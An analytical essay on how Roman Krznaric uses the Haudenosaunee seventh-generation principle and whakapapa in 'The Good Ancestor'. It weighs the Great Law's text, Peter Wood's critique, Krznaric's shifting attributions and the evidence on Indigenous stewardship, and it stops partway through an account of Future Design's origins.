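# Roman Krznaric's use of the Haudenosaunee seventh-generation principle and Indigenous long-term thinking

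## The seventh-generation principle in Haudenosaunee law and testimony

Roman Krznaric is a social philosopher whose book *The Good Ancestor* (2020) argues that people alive today owe their descendants much more than current politics and business give them. One idea he draws on is a rule of the Haudenosaunee, a confederacy of six Indigenous nations in north-eastern North America, that leaders should judge a decision by its effect on the seventh generation to come. The rule's origin is hard to trace because the Haudenosaunee keep their law in speech and ceremony, and the best-known written version does not contain the rule in its familiar form.

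### The confederacy and its law

Older English texts call the Haudenosaunee the Iroquois. The Pluralism Project's *Haudenosaunee Iroquois Religion and Politics* translates their own name as "the people of the Longhouse". Five nations (the Mohawk, Oneida, Onondaga, Cayuga and Seneca) founded the confederacy to stop fighting one another, and the Tuscarora joined in 1722. Tradition credits the peace to a man known as the Peacemaker. The Haudenosaunee speak his personal name only when they install chiefs, as Oren Lyons explained in *Looking Toward the Seventh Generation*, a 2008 talk at the University of Arizona. Lyons, whom Krznaric quotes, is a faithkeeper of the Onondaga Nation, an officer who looks after its ceremonies and traditions.

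The Peacemaker's teaching is the Great Law of Peace, an oral constitution. Its age is disputed. Lyons puts the founding "some thousand years ago", while Gerald Murphy, in *About the Iroquois Constitution*, reports estimates of 1390 and of 1450 to 1500. No document from the time exists to confirm any of these dates.

Clan mothers choose the fifty chiefs of the Grand Council, and can warn and then depose them. According to the Haudenosaunee Confederacy's *Confederacy Structure* page, the Onondaga open the meeting with thanks to the earth and announce the question. The Mohawk and Seneca chiefs reach a view first and pass it across the fire to the Oneida and Cayuga chiefs, who reach their own and send the matter back for confirmation. It then goes to the Onondaga, who settle the question if the two sides disagree. If the sides agree, the Onondaga may object only if they think the plan conflicts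 with the Great Law. The council aims for unanimity, and Arthur C. Parker's *The Constitution of the Five Nations* (1916) describes unanimity as the condition for passing any question.

Parker was the archaeologist of the New York State Museum, and his bulletin contains the English text that most people now mean when they cite the Great Law. For generations, certain chiefs had memorized the law, using belts and strings of wampum (shell beads) to recall each provision. Many of the belts were lost. Seth Newhouse, a Mohawk, wrote down a version in what Parker called "Indian English", and Albert Cusick, an Onondaga-Tuscarora authority on the law, spent more than a month correcting it. Newhouse also removed every reference to the "Long House of the Five Nations", because some older chiefs felt that the religious reformer Handsome Lake had attached the name to his own teaching. A council of chiefs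 compiled a second manuscript, which Parker also printed.

So the 1916 text is good evidence of what two knowledgeable men accepted as the law in about 1910. It is much weaker evidence of what the law left out, because at least one of them is known to have removed a central image for reasons specific to his own time.

### Clause 28 and the number seven

Clause 28 sets out the installation of a chief. The candidate hands over four strings of wampum, one span long and bound together at one end, as a pledge that he will live by the constitution and act justly. The speaker of the council presents him, and the chiefs on the opposite side of the fire crown him with deer's antlers, the emblem of office. In the transcription that Murphy circulated, they first tell him that the thickness of his skin "shall be seven spans". A span is the width of an outstretched hand, so seven spans are about five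 feet. The chiefs then explain that he must be proof against anger, offence and criticism.

They then ask him to be patient and calm, to cast self-interest "into oblivion", and to listen to his nephews and nieces if they scold him for doing wrong. They turn to the future only at the end, when they tell him to look to the welfare of the whole people and to keep in view "not only the present but also the coming generations". These include people whose faces are still beneath the surface of the ground, "the unborn of the future Nation".

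The clause therefore mentions both the number seven and a duty to the unborn, but it does not connect them. Clause 24 repeats the seven spans without mentioning descendants. Clause 57, on the five bound arrows that stand for the union, directs the nations to legislate together "for the interest of future generations" but gives no number. The statement on posters and packaging that we must consider the impact on the seventh generation in every deliberation is not in this text or in the other written transcriptions of the law.

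A chief who ignored his duty to the unborn could still, at least in principle, lose his title. Under clause 19, a chief who plainly "has not in mind the welfare of the people" gets three warnings, and then the war chiefs remove him on the orders of the women who hold the title. Clause 28 counts the coming generations as part of that welfare.

### What Haudenosaunee speakers say

The number seven comes from testimony. In a 1980 essay, "An Iroquois Perspective", Lyons wrote that one of the first mandates given to chiefs was to make every decision relate to the welfare of the seventh generation to come, and he has said much the same ever since. In the 2008 talk, he recounted the Peacemaker's charge to the first fifty chiefs. They would need skin seven spans thick, "like the bark of a tree", and the abuse would come from family and friends, not from enemies. In council they were to decide on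 behalf of "the seventh generation coming", not for themselves, their families or even their own generation. The unborn, in this account, are helpless and lie "layer upon layer waiting their time".

Lyons's wording varies. In a statement that appears in PBS's *Seven Generations*, he has the Peacemaker speak of "the seven generations coming", which includes every generation up to the seventh, while the other version refers only to a single distant one. Speakers vary a teaching when they retell it, so it would be a mistake to treat any one of his sentences as the text of a statute.

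Others give the same number. *Thursday Thinkpiece* (2019), an excerpt from a book on the Great Law by Kayanesenh Paul Williams, a lawyer who has acted for Indigenous nations for forty years, quotes a 1989 essay by the Seneca historian John Mohawk. Mohawk took the Peacemaker's idea of righteousness to mean the best thinking of collective minds, based on the assumption that a sane world must provide a safe environment for children "seven generations into the future". The page *We are responsible for seven generations* quotes a 1992 book in which the Onondaga clan mother Audrey Shenandoah called the responsibility part of "my tradition". These witnesses are not fully independent, because Mohawk and Lyons taught at the same university in Buffalo and published a book together, and Shenandoah belonged to Lyons's nation. But they have standing to say what the law is, and the law itself creates the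 office of clan mother.

To meet this duty, Lyons tells his audience to sit in a circle with family and community, talk until they find a way forward, and share what they have. He also connects the duty to thanksgiving, arguing that people who give thanks for water and fish are less likely to use them up. He cites the collapse of the Atlantic cod as an example of what happens without such gratitude. He adds that somebody was looking out for him seven generations ago, "or else I wouldn't be here", so every living person is already somebody's seventh generation.

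The Mohawk scholar Scott Manning Stevens gives a plainer example in *What Does Seventh-Generation Thinking Mean?*, an interview with Renée Gadoua (2024). A community has to decide whether to allow a dam or a road on its territory. The road looks good now, but the community's members must ask what they would think of the decision if they were the seventh generation. Stevens calls this "an act of imagination, not research" and adds that there is no data.

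Doug George-Kanentiio (2020), in *A Voice from the Eastern Door*, writes for his own community at Akwesasne, on the St Lawrence River, and is the most demanding of the three. He calls the principle "a lawful obligation". It requires planting tens of thousands of trees of many species, training children to withstand floods and destructive winds, teaching the Great Law in classrooms as well as at its annual recitation, and signing no contracts with pipeline companies. It also covers language and culture. He says an earlier generation of Mohawks lived up to it when they needed a government agent's pass to leave the reservation and nearly starved, but still planted trees and handed on what they knew. He and the principle's sharpest critic both worry that the phrase is turning into a slogan.

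### Peter Wood's "modern myth"

That critic is the anthropologist Peter Wood, who wrote the essay *Seventh Generation Sustainability* for the National Association of Scholars, a US academic group that he has led as president. Wood searched the published Great Law for the quotation and found "not a word" of it. He did find the seven spans of skin, and suggested that the quotation came from somebody who had misremembered them or "just made it up". He looked for its source on Wikipedia and could trace it only to the head of Seventh Generation, a household-products company. He suspected "a modern myth disguising itself as ancient Native American lore", and compared it to older travellers' tales, such as Herodotus's report that the Persians debated every weighty matter once drunk and once sober.

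Wood is right that the Great Law does not contain the quotation, so it is wrong to print it as the Law's words. He was more careful about the wider charge than his title suggests. He left open the possibility of a real tradition, asked whether the belief was pre-contact, colonial or more widespread, and admitted that he had no library available.

Lyons's essay appeared in 1980, eight years before the company existed, so the phrase cannot have begun as marketing. The theory that it came from misremembering the passage about skin is also weak, at least for Lyons, who uses the number seven for both the generations and the skin in the same speech and clearly distinguishes them. The version of the quotation that Wood found on Wikipedia ends with a remark about skin as thick as pine bark, a detail that appears in Lyons's telling but not in clause 28. The popular sentence looks more like a garbled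 piece of spoken teaching than an invention, although somebody could have mixed up the two sevens before 1980 without leaving any evidence in print.

The Haudenosaunee case against this kind of scepticism is older and broader than any dispute with Wood. An oral law is what its keepers recite and practise, and a transcript records only one telling. Lyons says in *Great Tribal Leaders of Modern Times* (2004), "We didn't learn that story, we lived it." Williams describes the Great Law as resting on principle rather than detail, which makes searching for exact words a poor test of its content. His full treatment, *Kayanerenkó:wa* (2018), includes a section called "Considering the Coming Seven Generations" in the part on the constitution, among the symbols of the law and the rules for chiefs. The newspaper Two Row Times, with Canadian courts and academics in mind, argues that nobody could slip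 a change into a recitation because a whole community would be present to correct the speaker.

This answers the argument from silence but does not supply a date. Public correction guards against one person's invention, but not against a change that everyone comes to accept, and the law allows such changes. Clause 16 lets the council adopt a new provision and call it "Added to the Rafters". The claim in Two Row Times that the law has stayed the same "over millennia" is hard to reconcile with that clause, or with the several differing versions of the law. But the clause also weakens Wood's argument, because if the seventh-generation principle entered the teaching in 1750 or 1950, and the chiefs and clan mothers took it up, it would still be Haudenosaunee law despite being recent.

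A duty to the unborn had appeared in print as part of the Great Law by 1916. Testimony shows that office-holders have included the seventh generation in the teaching since at least 1980. Neither the printed sources nor the testimony shows that the count of seven dates from before Europeans arrived. The rule's spread doesn't help date it either. The Sault Tribe, a Chippewa people of the Great Lakes, teaches that decisions are made "with an eye to the seventh generation", but the two peoples could have inherited the idea from a common source, or one could have borrowed it recently.

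Wood also objected that nobody can know the effects of a decision a century and a half ahead, and that the rule does not specify whether to leave descendants a rich economy or untouched resources. This objection does not depend on the principle's age. Stevens in effect grants the first point when he says that there is no data, but under his version of the rule, people take up a point of view, which they can do without a forecast. The second point is harder to answer, because two people can both imagine the seventh generation in good faith and still disagree about the road.

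### Counting the generations

The seven generations are usually counted forward from the people making the decision. They span 175 years at 25 years per generation, or 210 years at 30. If the people deciding count themselves as the first generation, the seventh is six generations away, at 150 or 180 years, which may be how Wood arrived at his "150 years or more".

Another reading puts one's own generation in the middle, with three before it and three after. The whole span is still 175 or 210 years, but the forward part shrinks to 75 or 90, which is a much lighter demand, since a child born today may well live to see the end of it. This reading has the merit of making people heirs as well as ancestors. It also resembles what Rick Hill, who is Tuscarora, says on the PBS page, where "our job in the middle" is to join the first people who walked the earth to those not yet born. But Hill doesn't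 give a number of generations, and Lyons always describes the seventh generation as "coming".

The exact number of generations may not matter. Seven recurs in the tradition. In the legend that Parker printed with the law, the sorcerer Adodarhoh has seven crooks in his body, and Hiawatha, the Peacemaker's ally, has seven daughters. The essay *peacemaking flows* quotes a passage from Williams's book that reads the phrase as a figure for distance. In his reading, to consider unto the seventh generation is to send one's thoughts further than the eye can follow, "downstream and around the bend in the river".

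## How Krznaric presents Indigenous ideas and what they do in his argument

Krznaric wants to persuade his readers, most of them in rich countries, that they owe something to people they will never meet. He uses the seventh-generation principle to support that claim, along with other material such as the philosophy of John Rawls and the sewers of Victorian London. His readers don't live under the Great Law, whereas Haudenosaunee speakers address the principle mainly to people who already do.

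### Where the material sits in the book

The six chapters in the middle part of Krznaric's *The Good Ancestor* (2020) describe six ways of thinking long-term. He summarised them that year in an essay for the Long Now Foundation, a Californian organisation that promotes long-term thinking and has made him a research fellow. Deep-time humility means remembering that human history is very short compared with the history of the cosmos. A legacy mindset is the wish to be remembered well by future generations. Intergenerational justice concerns what the living owe to those generations, and cathedral thinking is the habit of starting projects that will outlast their founders. Holistic forecasting maps several possible paths for civilisation, from breakdown to transformation. The sixth is a transcendent goal, which for Krznaric is to thrive within the limits of one planet. He thinks people need all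 six to deal with dangers such as pandemics, ecological collapse and AI-controlled weapons.

The essay treats whakapapa, the Māori word for genealogy, as part of the legacy mindset. The seventh-generation principle comes under justice and appears in the title of the book's fifth chapter, "Intergenerational Justice: Reasons to Respect the Seventh Generation". Krznaric separates legacy, which is about how later people will remember us, from justice, which is about our responsibilities to them whether they remember us or not. Whakapapa therefore serves mainly to motivate concern for later people, and the seventh-generation principle to show that we have obligations to them.

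Krznaric makes most use of whakapapa at the end of a magazine essay, *Future generations deserve good ancestors. Will you be one?* (Krznaric, 2020). After giving his philosophical arguments, he concedes that it is hard to feel a connection with people whose voices we cannot hear, and suggests that whakapapa "could provide the inspiration we need". He pictures a chain of life running from the dead through the living to the unborn, with a light that happens to fall on the present. Whakapapa widens the light until everyone in the chain is "here in the room with us". In a 2020 interview, FUTURES Podcast's *Cultivating Long Term Thinking w/ Roman Krznaric*, he adds that this sense of company can make death less frightening.

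The book also quotes Julia Whaipooti, a Māori lawyer and children's rights campaigner, in a passage included in Goodreads' *The Good Ancestor Quotes*: "We are all grandchildren and we are all ancestors." She says that her *mokopuna*, which the book translates as "future generations", drive her to leave the world better than she found it. The RIBA Journal describes a similar exercise in the book, in which readers take a series of steps that connect them to past generations, imagine a young person they know giving a speech at the age of 90 about the legacy they left, and then write the speech.

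The scholarly chapter *Indigenous philosophy and intergenerational justice* opens with a line from the Māori lawyer Moana Jackson, who called whakapapa "a series of never-ending beginnings". That open-endedness suits Krznaric, who wants concern for the future to have no cut-off. But whakapapa sets no number of generations and no procedure for making decisions, so, as he presents it, it gives no guidance on how much people should give up.

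### The four arguments beside the seventh generation

For that he turns to philosophy. The justice chapter sets four arguments beside the seventh generation, each with a short name.

- **The Arrow** comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. If I shoot an arrow into a wood and wound somebody I couldn't see, the distance between us is no excuse, and Parfit says the same of distance in time. Krznaric's example is nuclear waste, an arrow that stays in flight for millennia.
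- **The Scales** puts everyone now alive on one side and everyone yet to be born on the other. The unborn outweigh the living by sheer number.
- **The Blindfold** adapts Rawls's "veil of ignorance", in which people decide how to share out resources without knowing what place in society they will occupy. Applied across time, they don't know which generation they will belong to either.
- **The Baton** extends the Golden Rule: treat future generations as you would have wanted past generations to treat you.

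These arguments are for people of any nation or ancestry, and none of them mentions seven generations. Like the principle, they challenge discounting, the economist's practice of giving benefits less weight the later they arrive. Krznaric says that governments typically use rates of 2 to 4 per cent a year, and that benefits more than about 50 years away then look negligible. That slightly overstates the effect at 50 years, when a benefit still keeps 37 per cent of its value at the lower rate and 14 per cent at the higher one. His claim is fair for the seventh generation, because after 175 years a benefit keeps only about a thirtieth of its value at 2 per cent and about a thousandth at 4 per cent. A council that discounted at those rates could not also make the seventh generation's welfare a test of every decision.

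### Changing attributions

Krznaric attributes the principle differently from text to text. The book quotes a member of the Turtle Clan of the Onondaga Nation, "part of the Iroquois Confederacy". His slides for Ireland's Citizens' Assembly on Biodiversity Loss, *How to Be a Good Ancestor* (Krznaric, 2022), attribute almost the same words to Oren Lyons by name and use "Haudenosaunee" instead of "Iroquois".

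Elsewhere he attributes the principle more vaguely. The Long Now essay calls seventh-generation decision-making an ethic of "some Native American peoples such as the Oglala Lakota Nation in South Dakota". On the FUTURES Podcast he calls it an "Iroquois idea or Lakota nation idea". In his 2020 TED talk, transcribed in Amara's *How to be a good ancestor*, he says "many" Native American communities practise it. In *A Conversation with Roman Krznaric*, a magazine interview from the first year of the pandemic, he told Sarah Darmody that "some Iroquois peoples" talked about it. The web page for *How Can We Be Good Ancestors?* (2025), his talk at the MAD7 symposium, mentions only "Indigenous traditions of long-term thinking", but it reads like the organisers' blurb, so it is poor evidence of what he said on stage.

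Krznaric seems to be precise when he quotes somebody but loose when he summarises. The Onondaga quotation and the Lakota attribution both date from 2020, so the difference doesn't show him becoming more or less careful over time.

The loose versions change the content. The Oglala Lakota are a Plains people outside the confederacy. They may well hold a similar principle, but they don't have the Great Law's system of clan mothers, warnings and removal from office to enforce it. Lyons describes a mandate given to chiefs, while the Long Now essay describes communities as already considering effects seven generations away when they make decisions. The essay's claim needs evidence from actual decisions, because a mandate can exist even if people often break it.

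On the podcast, Krznaric said that the practice is "well documented" and has been "for a couple of hundred years". The written record is much thinner, at least for the Haudenosaunee. The duty to the unborn appears in the 1916 text, and the number seven appears in Lyons's 1980 essay.

### What he uses the Indigenous examples for

Krznaric has to show that people can think long-term. He tells the podcast that an ancient "marshmallow brain", drawn to instant rewards, competes with a newer "acorn brain" that plans, and that the marshmallow brain is more dominant. The example of a culture that trains its leaders to think of distant descendants suggests that upbringing can shift the balance, though cathedrals and sewers are more visible evidence of the same thing.

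The Indigenous examples are better at answering an objection Krznaric raises himself in the Darmody interview, that caring about the far future looks like a privilege. His father, who reached Australia as a Polish refugee in the early 1950s, was "just trying to live". Krznaric replies that people on the social margins are often more engaged in long-term thinking than the well-off, and cites Black Lives Matter, Iroquois peoples and Māori. A few examples can't show that marginalized people are more engaged, but they are enough for his argument, which only needs to refute the claim that long-term thinking is limited to the well-off.

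The principle also supplies a moral ideal, which most of his other examples lack. Krznaric is clear that planning far ahead is not good in itself. Hitler wanted a Thousand Year Reich, the rulers of North Korea plan for their heirs, and a former head of Goldman Sachs boasted of being "long-term greedy". A cathedral shows that its builders were patient, but not whom they meant to serve. The seventh-generation principle specifies who should benefit and makes their welfare the test, so Krznaric has good reason to discuss it under justice and cover cathedrals in a separate chapter.

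Krznaric sets a hundred years as the minimum for calling anything long-term. Seven generations, which he puts at 150 or 200 years, exceeds that minimum and is much easier to remember. His TED talk mentions seventh-generation decision-making only once, in passing, but SubjectToClimate's teaching guide *How to Be a Good Ancestor* describes the whole talk as about the need to think at least seven generations ahead. *We are all ancestors in training*, an essay in New Zealand's The Spinoff, advises leaders to "ask the seventh-generation question" at their next meeting and notice who looks uncomfortable.

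Krznaric drops the number when he thinks it will put people off. He told the podcast that in a briefing for British MPs that week he had asked them to think "30, 50 years" ahead, not seven generations. Some listeners do not respond to the language of Indigenous cosmology, he said, and the change is "really just a sense of packaging". Thirty years is about one generation, and a chief who shortened the horizon that much would be abandoning the rule. Krznaric can treat it as a reasonable compromise because he sees the rule as only one way of getting people to look further ahead.

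Finally, he traces present-day movements to Indigenous ideas. In the Long Now essay, he calls the principle an inspiration for Our Children's Trust, which sued the US government on behalf of 21 young people to establish a right to a safe climate, and for Future Design, a Japanese method in which residents plan their town as if they lived in a future year. On the podcast he says that both are "directly inspired" by it. This historical claim could be checked against what the founders wrote or said. Neither the essay nor the interview includes such a statement from the founders of Our Children's Trust, and in the TED talk he describes the lawsuit without mentioning the principle.

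He is more careful about Future Library, an artwork by Katie Paterson in which a writer deposits an unread manuscript every year until 2114. He calls it "a kind of Western expression" of seventh-generation thinking and whakapapa. He is claiming a resemblance, which could hold even if Paterson had neither idea in mind.

### The 6.75 trillion

The link between the Indigenous material and the philosophy is weakest in one sentence of the Long Now essay. Just before it, Krznaric sets out the Scales, using a calculation by the writer Richard Fisher. About 100 billion people have lived and died in the past 50,000 years, and 7.7 billion were alive at the time of writing. If this century's birth rate continues, 6.75 trillion more will be born in the next 50,000 years, 135 billion of them in the next thousand. Krznaric asks how we could ignore their wellbeing, then says that "such thinking is embodied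 in" seventh-generation decision-making.

The two ideas cover very different stretches of time. At 135 billion births per millennium, about 27 billion people would be born in 200 years, which is 1/250 of 6.75 trillion.

| Whom the Scales weighs | Births at Krznaric's rate | Compared with the 7.7 billion alive |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone born in the next 50,000 years | 6.75 trillion | about 880 times as many |
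| Everyone born in the next 1,000 years | 135 billion | about 18 times as many |
| Everyone born in the next 200 years | 27 billion | 3.5 times as many |
| The seventh generation alone (25 to 30 years of births) | 3.4 to 4 billion | about half as many |

Over the 200-year Haudenosaunee horizon, the unborn outnumber the living by 3.5 to one, so the Scales still tips towards them and Krznaric's argument holds. But it justifies much smaller sacrifices by the living than it does at 880 to one, the ratio over his longer horizon, where a tiny benefit to each future person could justify almost any sacrifice. If the rule refers to the seventh generation alone, as Lyons's usual wording suggests, the living outnumber the people it protects and the Scales tips the other way.

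The deeper mismatch is that the Haudenosaunee principle doesn't involve counting people. A chief must ask whether a decision will be good for the seventh generation, however many descendants the nation expects. In a headcount, a people that expects to shrink owes its descendants less, which would be a strange lesson to draw from the Haudenosaunee, since colonisation greatly reduced their numbers and land.

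The essay condenses a chapter into a few paragraphs, and "such thinking" may mean only that future people matter, which is uncontroversial. But if Krznaric wants a philosophical argument that resembles the principle, the Baton is much closer. Lyons also reasons from what earlier people did for him to what he should do for later ones. The Arrow fits too, because the archer is negligent even if he wounds only one stranger in the wood. Resilience's *Seventh Generation vs. (sigh) 'Longtermism'* (2023) goes further and sets the principle against longtermism, the philosophical view that gives great moral weight to the very distant future. It places the seventh generation at "the far horizon of physical contact", since a person in the middle of such a chain might hold the hand of an ancestor born long before and, in old age, of a descendant who will live long after, but could have no such contact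 with anyone 50,000 years away.

### From one nation's unborn to everyone's

Krznaric wants his readers to serve what he calls the "universal strangers of the future". Under clause 28 of the Great Law, the chief has a duty to the whole people and to "the unborn of the future Nation". They are members of his own community, so they are not strangers to him in the way Krznaric means.

This is a gap by Krznaric's own standard, because he criticises Norway for something similar. He tells Darmody that Norway saves oil money for its future citizens and invests in their health and education while selling oil and gas that will harm people elsewhere. Its concern for the future extends only to its own people, so "there's a need to universalise the idea of the good ancestor". The comparison isn't exact, because Norway's fault is partly the harm it exports, while clause 28 neither permits nor forbids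 harm to the descendants of the Haudenosaunee's neighbours.

Other parts of Haudenosaunee tradition are more inclusive. According to *peacemaking flows*, the Peacemaker's message went out in all four directions and welcomed anyone who embraced it, which widens the family, but only to those who choose to join. The creation teaching extends concern regardless of membership. A University of Alberta page describes the human purpose as sustaining "all Life in Creation", not just our own species. This teaching supports Krznaric better than the seventh-generation rule does, and it does not depend on a specific number of generations.

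Krznaric's own case for universalising starts from his daughter. He imagines her at her ninetieth birthday party, among family and friends, holding her first great-grandchild and wondering what the baby will need. The answer includes other people, air, food and a living world. He said in RNZ's *Roman Krznaric* (2020), "if I care about her life, I need to care about all life". He calls the exercise a bridge from personal legacy to transcendent legacy.

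Krznaric's concern for his daughter gives him a reason to protect other people from harms that everyone shares, such as damage to the atmosphere, because no family can protect only its own descendants from them. The reason is weaker for harms that stay in one place. If a rich country buries dangerous waste in a poor one, the people who live near the site may never affect his daughter's descendants, and concern for her then gives no reason to protect them. Her dependence on others also makes them matter as a means to her welfare, whereas Krznaric wants them to matter for their own sake.

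Krznaric has a better argument in genealogy than in the birthday party. A child seven generations from now will have up to 128 ancestors in the present generation, and none of them can know who the others will be. Caring for one's own seventh generation therefore means caring for the descendants of many strangers. This is close to the idea he wants whakapapa to convey when he stretches a word for genealogy to mean a "great chain of life". The genealogical argument still leaves out people whose family lines never join one's own.

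The principle could also cover all future people without stretching any tradition, if every nation applied it to its own descendants. That would still leave harms that cross borders, for which Krznaric needs Parfit's Arrow or Rawls's Blindfold, since these arguments apply regardless of whose descendants are harmed. The Haudenosaunee principle is good support for the claim that a people can owe a serious duty to its own distant descendants. The claim that this duty extends to all future people rests on Parfit, Rawls and the fact that all people share the same air.

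## What historical, ecological and experimental evidence shows

Krznaric's use of Indigenous examples rests partly on a claim about how people have behaved. He told Darmody that industrial societies have lost touch with the planet's ecological rhythms, which "so many indigenous peoples have stayed in touch with". Native American peoples, he said, are "the ones carrying a culture of ecological stewardship for the long term". He qualifies these claims slightly, saying "so many" instead of "all" and giving "some Iroquois peoples" as his example. But in these remarks he mentions none of the several Indigenous societies that exhausted a resource or killed off a species. The charge of romanticising is that such praise portrays Indigenous peoples as more uniformly wise or harmless than the evidence supports.

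### Extinctions and overhunting

The clearest case comes from New Zealand. Nine species of moa, large flightless birds, lived there when the Polynesian ancestors of the Māori arrived, probably in the late thirteenth century. The settlers hunted the birds, took their eggs and burned forest. The moa were extinct within roughly 150 years, or about six generations, so the settlers' seventh generation had none.

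Genealogy matters throughout Polynesia, so the settlers very probably brought something like whakapapa with them, but the birds still died out. The settlers may not have realised they were wiping them out, since they came from small tropical islands and had no experience of large, slow-breeding birds. Later Māori did draw a lesson from the loss. They had sayings comparing a dying people to the lost moa, and they used *rāhui*, temporary bans on taking food from a place, to let stocks recover.

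Krznaric told Darmody that "we are the future eaters", crediting the Australian zoologist Tim Flannery, who published *The Future Eaters* in 1994. In *The Best Books for Long-Term Thinking*, an interview with Henderson, he praised the book for its metaphor of consuming "the natural wealth of future generations". In both interviews, Krznaric applies the phrase to modern societies. Flannery applied it first to the original settlers of Australia and New Zealand, who in his account depleted animals that had never met a human hunter, and then to Europeans as the latest wave. He also argued that Aboriginal Australians later adapted to the poorer land they had made and managed it with care for many thousands of years.

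Scientists still disagree about how much of the Australian extinction was due to people rather than climate. But Krznaric takes the phrase "future eaters" from Flannery without the history it described, and that history makes his contrast between Indigenous stewards and modern future eaters less clear. It would fit another argument he wants to make, that a society can learn restraint after doing serious harm.

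The Americas also lost many large animals after people arrived. Quillette's *The Myth of Harmonious Indigenous Conservationism* (2020), a polemic, lists mammoths, mastodons, giant ground sloths, giant tortoises and birds with 16-foot wingspans, and attributes their loss to hunters who came from Siberia some 16,000 years ago. The cause is less certain than the article suggests, because the climate was also changing. Even if hunting was the cause, the hunters' behaviour is poor evidence about the values of their descendants hundreds of generations later.

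The anthropologist Shepard Krech made the best-known case against the picture of Native Americans living in harmony with nature in *The Ecological Indian* (1999). Krech doubted that hunting alone killed off the mammoths, and most of his book concerns later, better-documented periods. Plains hunters sometimes drove more bison over a cliff than they could butcher. Native hunters supplied the European trade in deerskins and beaver pelts until the animals became scarce in many places. Krech accepted that Native Americans knew their surroundings intimately, but he distinguished that knowledge from conservation, meaning deliberately leaving enough for later.

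The fur trade is the part of this history most relevant to the Haudenosaunee. Many historians have held that by about 1640 they had trapped most of the beaver in their own country, and then fought their neighbours partly to get more. Others doubt that the beaver had run out, or think the wars were mainly about taking captives to replace the dead. If the older view is right, there are at least two possible explanations. The seventh-generation principle may not yet have been part of the law, or the chiefs may have been unable to follow it while their enemies were buying guns with furs.

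### Replies to Krech

Vine Deloria Jr., a Standing Rock Sioux scholar, titled his review of the book "The Speculations of Krech". In *Red Earth, White Lies* (1995), he had already attacked the theory that early hunters exterminated the mammoths, arguing that it gave modern societies an excuse for their own destruction of nature. His warning about how people use the theory is fair, but it doesn't show that the theory is false. Deloria also rejected the theory that Native Americans' ancestors migrated from Siberia, which strong genetic evidence supports.

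Shilling, in *The Soul of Sustainability*, instead compares the scale of the damage. He concedes that Native Americans "did exploit and sometimes spoil parts of the land", but argues that in 13,000 years in North America they did far less harm than Westerners have done in a hundredth of the time. They built large cities and reshaped their surroundings, so they had the means to do worse. Once they had horses and rifles, they could probably have wiped out the bison, and Shilling believes they didn't because of "ecological restraint and spiritual reverence".

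The comparison is sound, but the explanation is much less secure, and Shilling himself offers several others. Mobile peoples could carry few possessions, so they had little reason to kill more than they could soon use. Their way of life kept populations low, and the continent had no cattle, pigs or sheep. He quotes the forester Aldo Leopold's remark that the Pueblo peoples of the Southwest "happened *not* to be equipped with range livestock", which was a matter of luck rather than wisdom. A small population without cattle would have left much of the land in good condition whatever it believed about its descendants.

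Two Indigenous writers, though not answering Krech directly, make narrower claims that fit the evidence better. The Anishinaabe campaigner Winona LaDuke, quoted in *Academia, Abstraction and the Anthropocene*, says only that "some cultures coexist pretty well" with nature. Kyle Whyte, a Potawatomi scholar, explains in *Our Ancestors' Dystopia* that Indigenous conservation projects tend to focus on particular local plants and animals that a community has long eaten, used in ceremony and told stories about. On Whyte's account, a people could look after its wild rice for centuries and still overhunt something else. Evidence about how a people treated one species would not show how it treated another, or whether Indigenous peoples in general are good ancestors.

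### Indigenous land today

The evidence about the present is better. Teegee (2020) writes that the lands and waters Indigenous peoples and local communities own, manage and use are "much healthier" than others, but his article is an opinion piece that gives no figures for the difference.

Richard Schuster and colleagues tested a version of this claim in 2019 for Australia, Brazil and Canada. They used the known ranges of birds, mammals, reptiles and amphibians to compare the number of species on Indigenous-managed land, in official protected areas and on randomly chosen unprotected land, covering more than 15,000 areas in all. In each country, the Indigenous land had slightly more species than the protected areas. This shows that the land is worth protecting, but not that Indigenous management is the reason, because settlers tended to take the most accessible and fertile land and leave the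 rest.

In a 2021 study, Jocelyne Sze and colleagues compared forests on Indigenous land across the tropics with forests on unprotected land that was similar in other respects, such as how hard it was to reach. Between 2010 and 2018, the Indigenous land lost about a fifth less forest than the matched land. Matching can't remove unmeasured differences, but a gap of that size is hard to explain by remoteness alone.

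Neither study measured long-term thinking. People may keep loggers out because they live in the forest and get their food there, rather than out of duty to the seventh generation. The results support Krznaric's remark to Darmody about stewardship, at least for the present day, but don't show whether the ideas he admires are the cause.

### The 80 per cent figure

A much stronger claim, that 80 per cent of the world's biodiversity lies in Indigenous territories, has circulated for more than two decades. According to Forests News' *Call to conservation community* (2024), it has appeared in academic articles and in forums such as the United Nations and the World Bank. *No basis for claim that 80% of biodiversity is found in Indigenous territories*, a comment in *Nature* by Fernández-Llamazares, Fa and colleagues (2024), showed that research does not support it. It is hard to see how research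 could, since biodiversity includes genes, species and whole ecosystems, and there is no agreed unit for adding them up and calculating a share.

The critics are not hostile to Indigenous land rights. The thirteen authors include staff of the Forest Peoples Programme, which campaigns for those rights. In *For decades, we've been told 80% of the world's biodiversity is found* (2024), an article for general readers, Garnett and Fernández-Llamazares say there is "ample evidence" of the importance of Indigenous peoples and their territories.

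Garnett and Fernández-Llamazares worry that the false number undermines that evidence. They hear people ask, on the sidelines of scientific and policy meetings, why so many species are declining if Indigenous peoples look after such a large share of them. The overstatement makes a real achievement look like a failure, and a negotiator who discovers that one statistic is false may distrust the sound ones. They accept that the figure may have helped Indigenous peoples in some ways. They also object to using any single number, because it cannot capture what different peoples do in different places.

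Shankland (2024), in *Why we need to watch our language around Indigenous territories and biodiversity*, accepts the research behind the correction but calls the *Nature* headline "very unhelpful". Someone who reads only the words "No basis for claim" could easily conclude that there is no longer a good case for Indigenous stewardship.

Krznaric's argument does not depend on the 80 per cent figure, but the episode is relevant because he also holds up Indigenous peoples as an example to a wide audience. A reader who learns about the moa's extinction after reading his praise may reject more of his argument than the extinction warrants.

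### Where Future Design came from

Krznaric's best evidence that seventh-generation thinking could work elsewhere is Future Design, a Japanese planning method. In Involve's *Does democracy need time rebellion*, he repeats his claim that Future Design is "directly inspired by" the seventh-generation principle. Future Design's founder, the economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo, gives a slightly different order of events.

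In March 2012 Saijo gave a seminar at the University of Massachusetts. Over dinner afterwards, the guests discussed climate change and public debt, problems in which one side of the dispute has not been born yet. Saijo recalls in *Beginning of Future Design* that he proposed choosing some living people to act as an imaginary future generation and negotiate with the rest. He called this the "Ministry of the Future". Laura Stranlund, his host's wife, then told him that the Iroquois already decided such matters from the viewpoint of the seventh generation. Saijo was "shocked", and spent the night reading about them online. His account for the Future Design Research Center also says that he made the proposal before he heard about the Iroquois practice.

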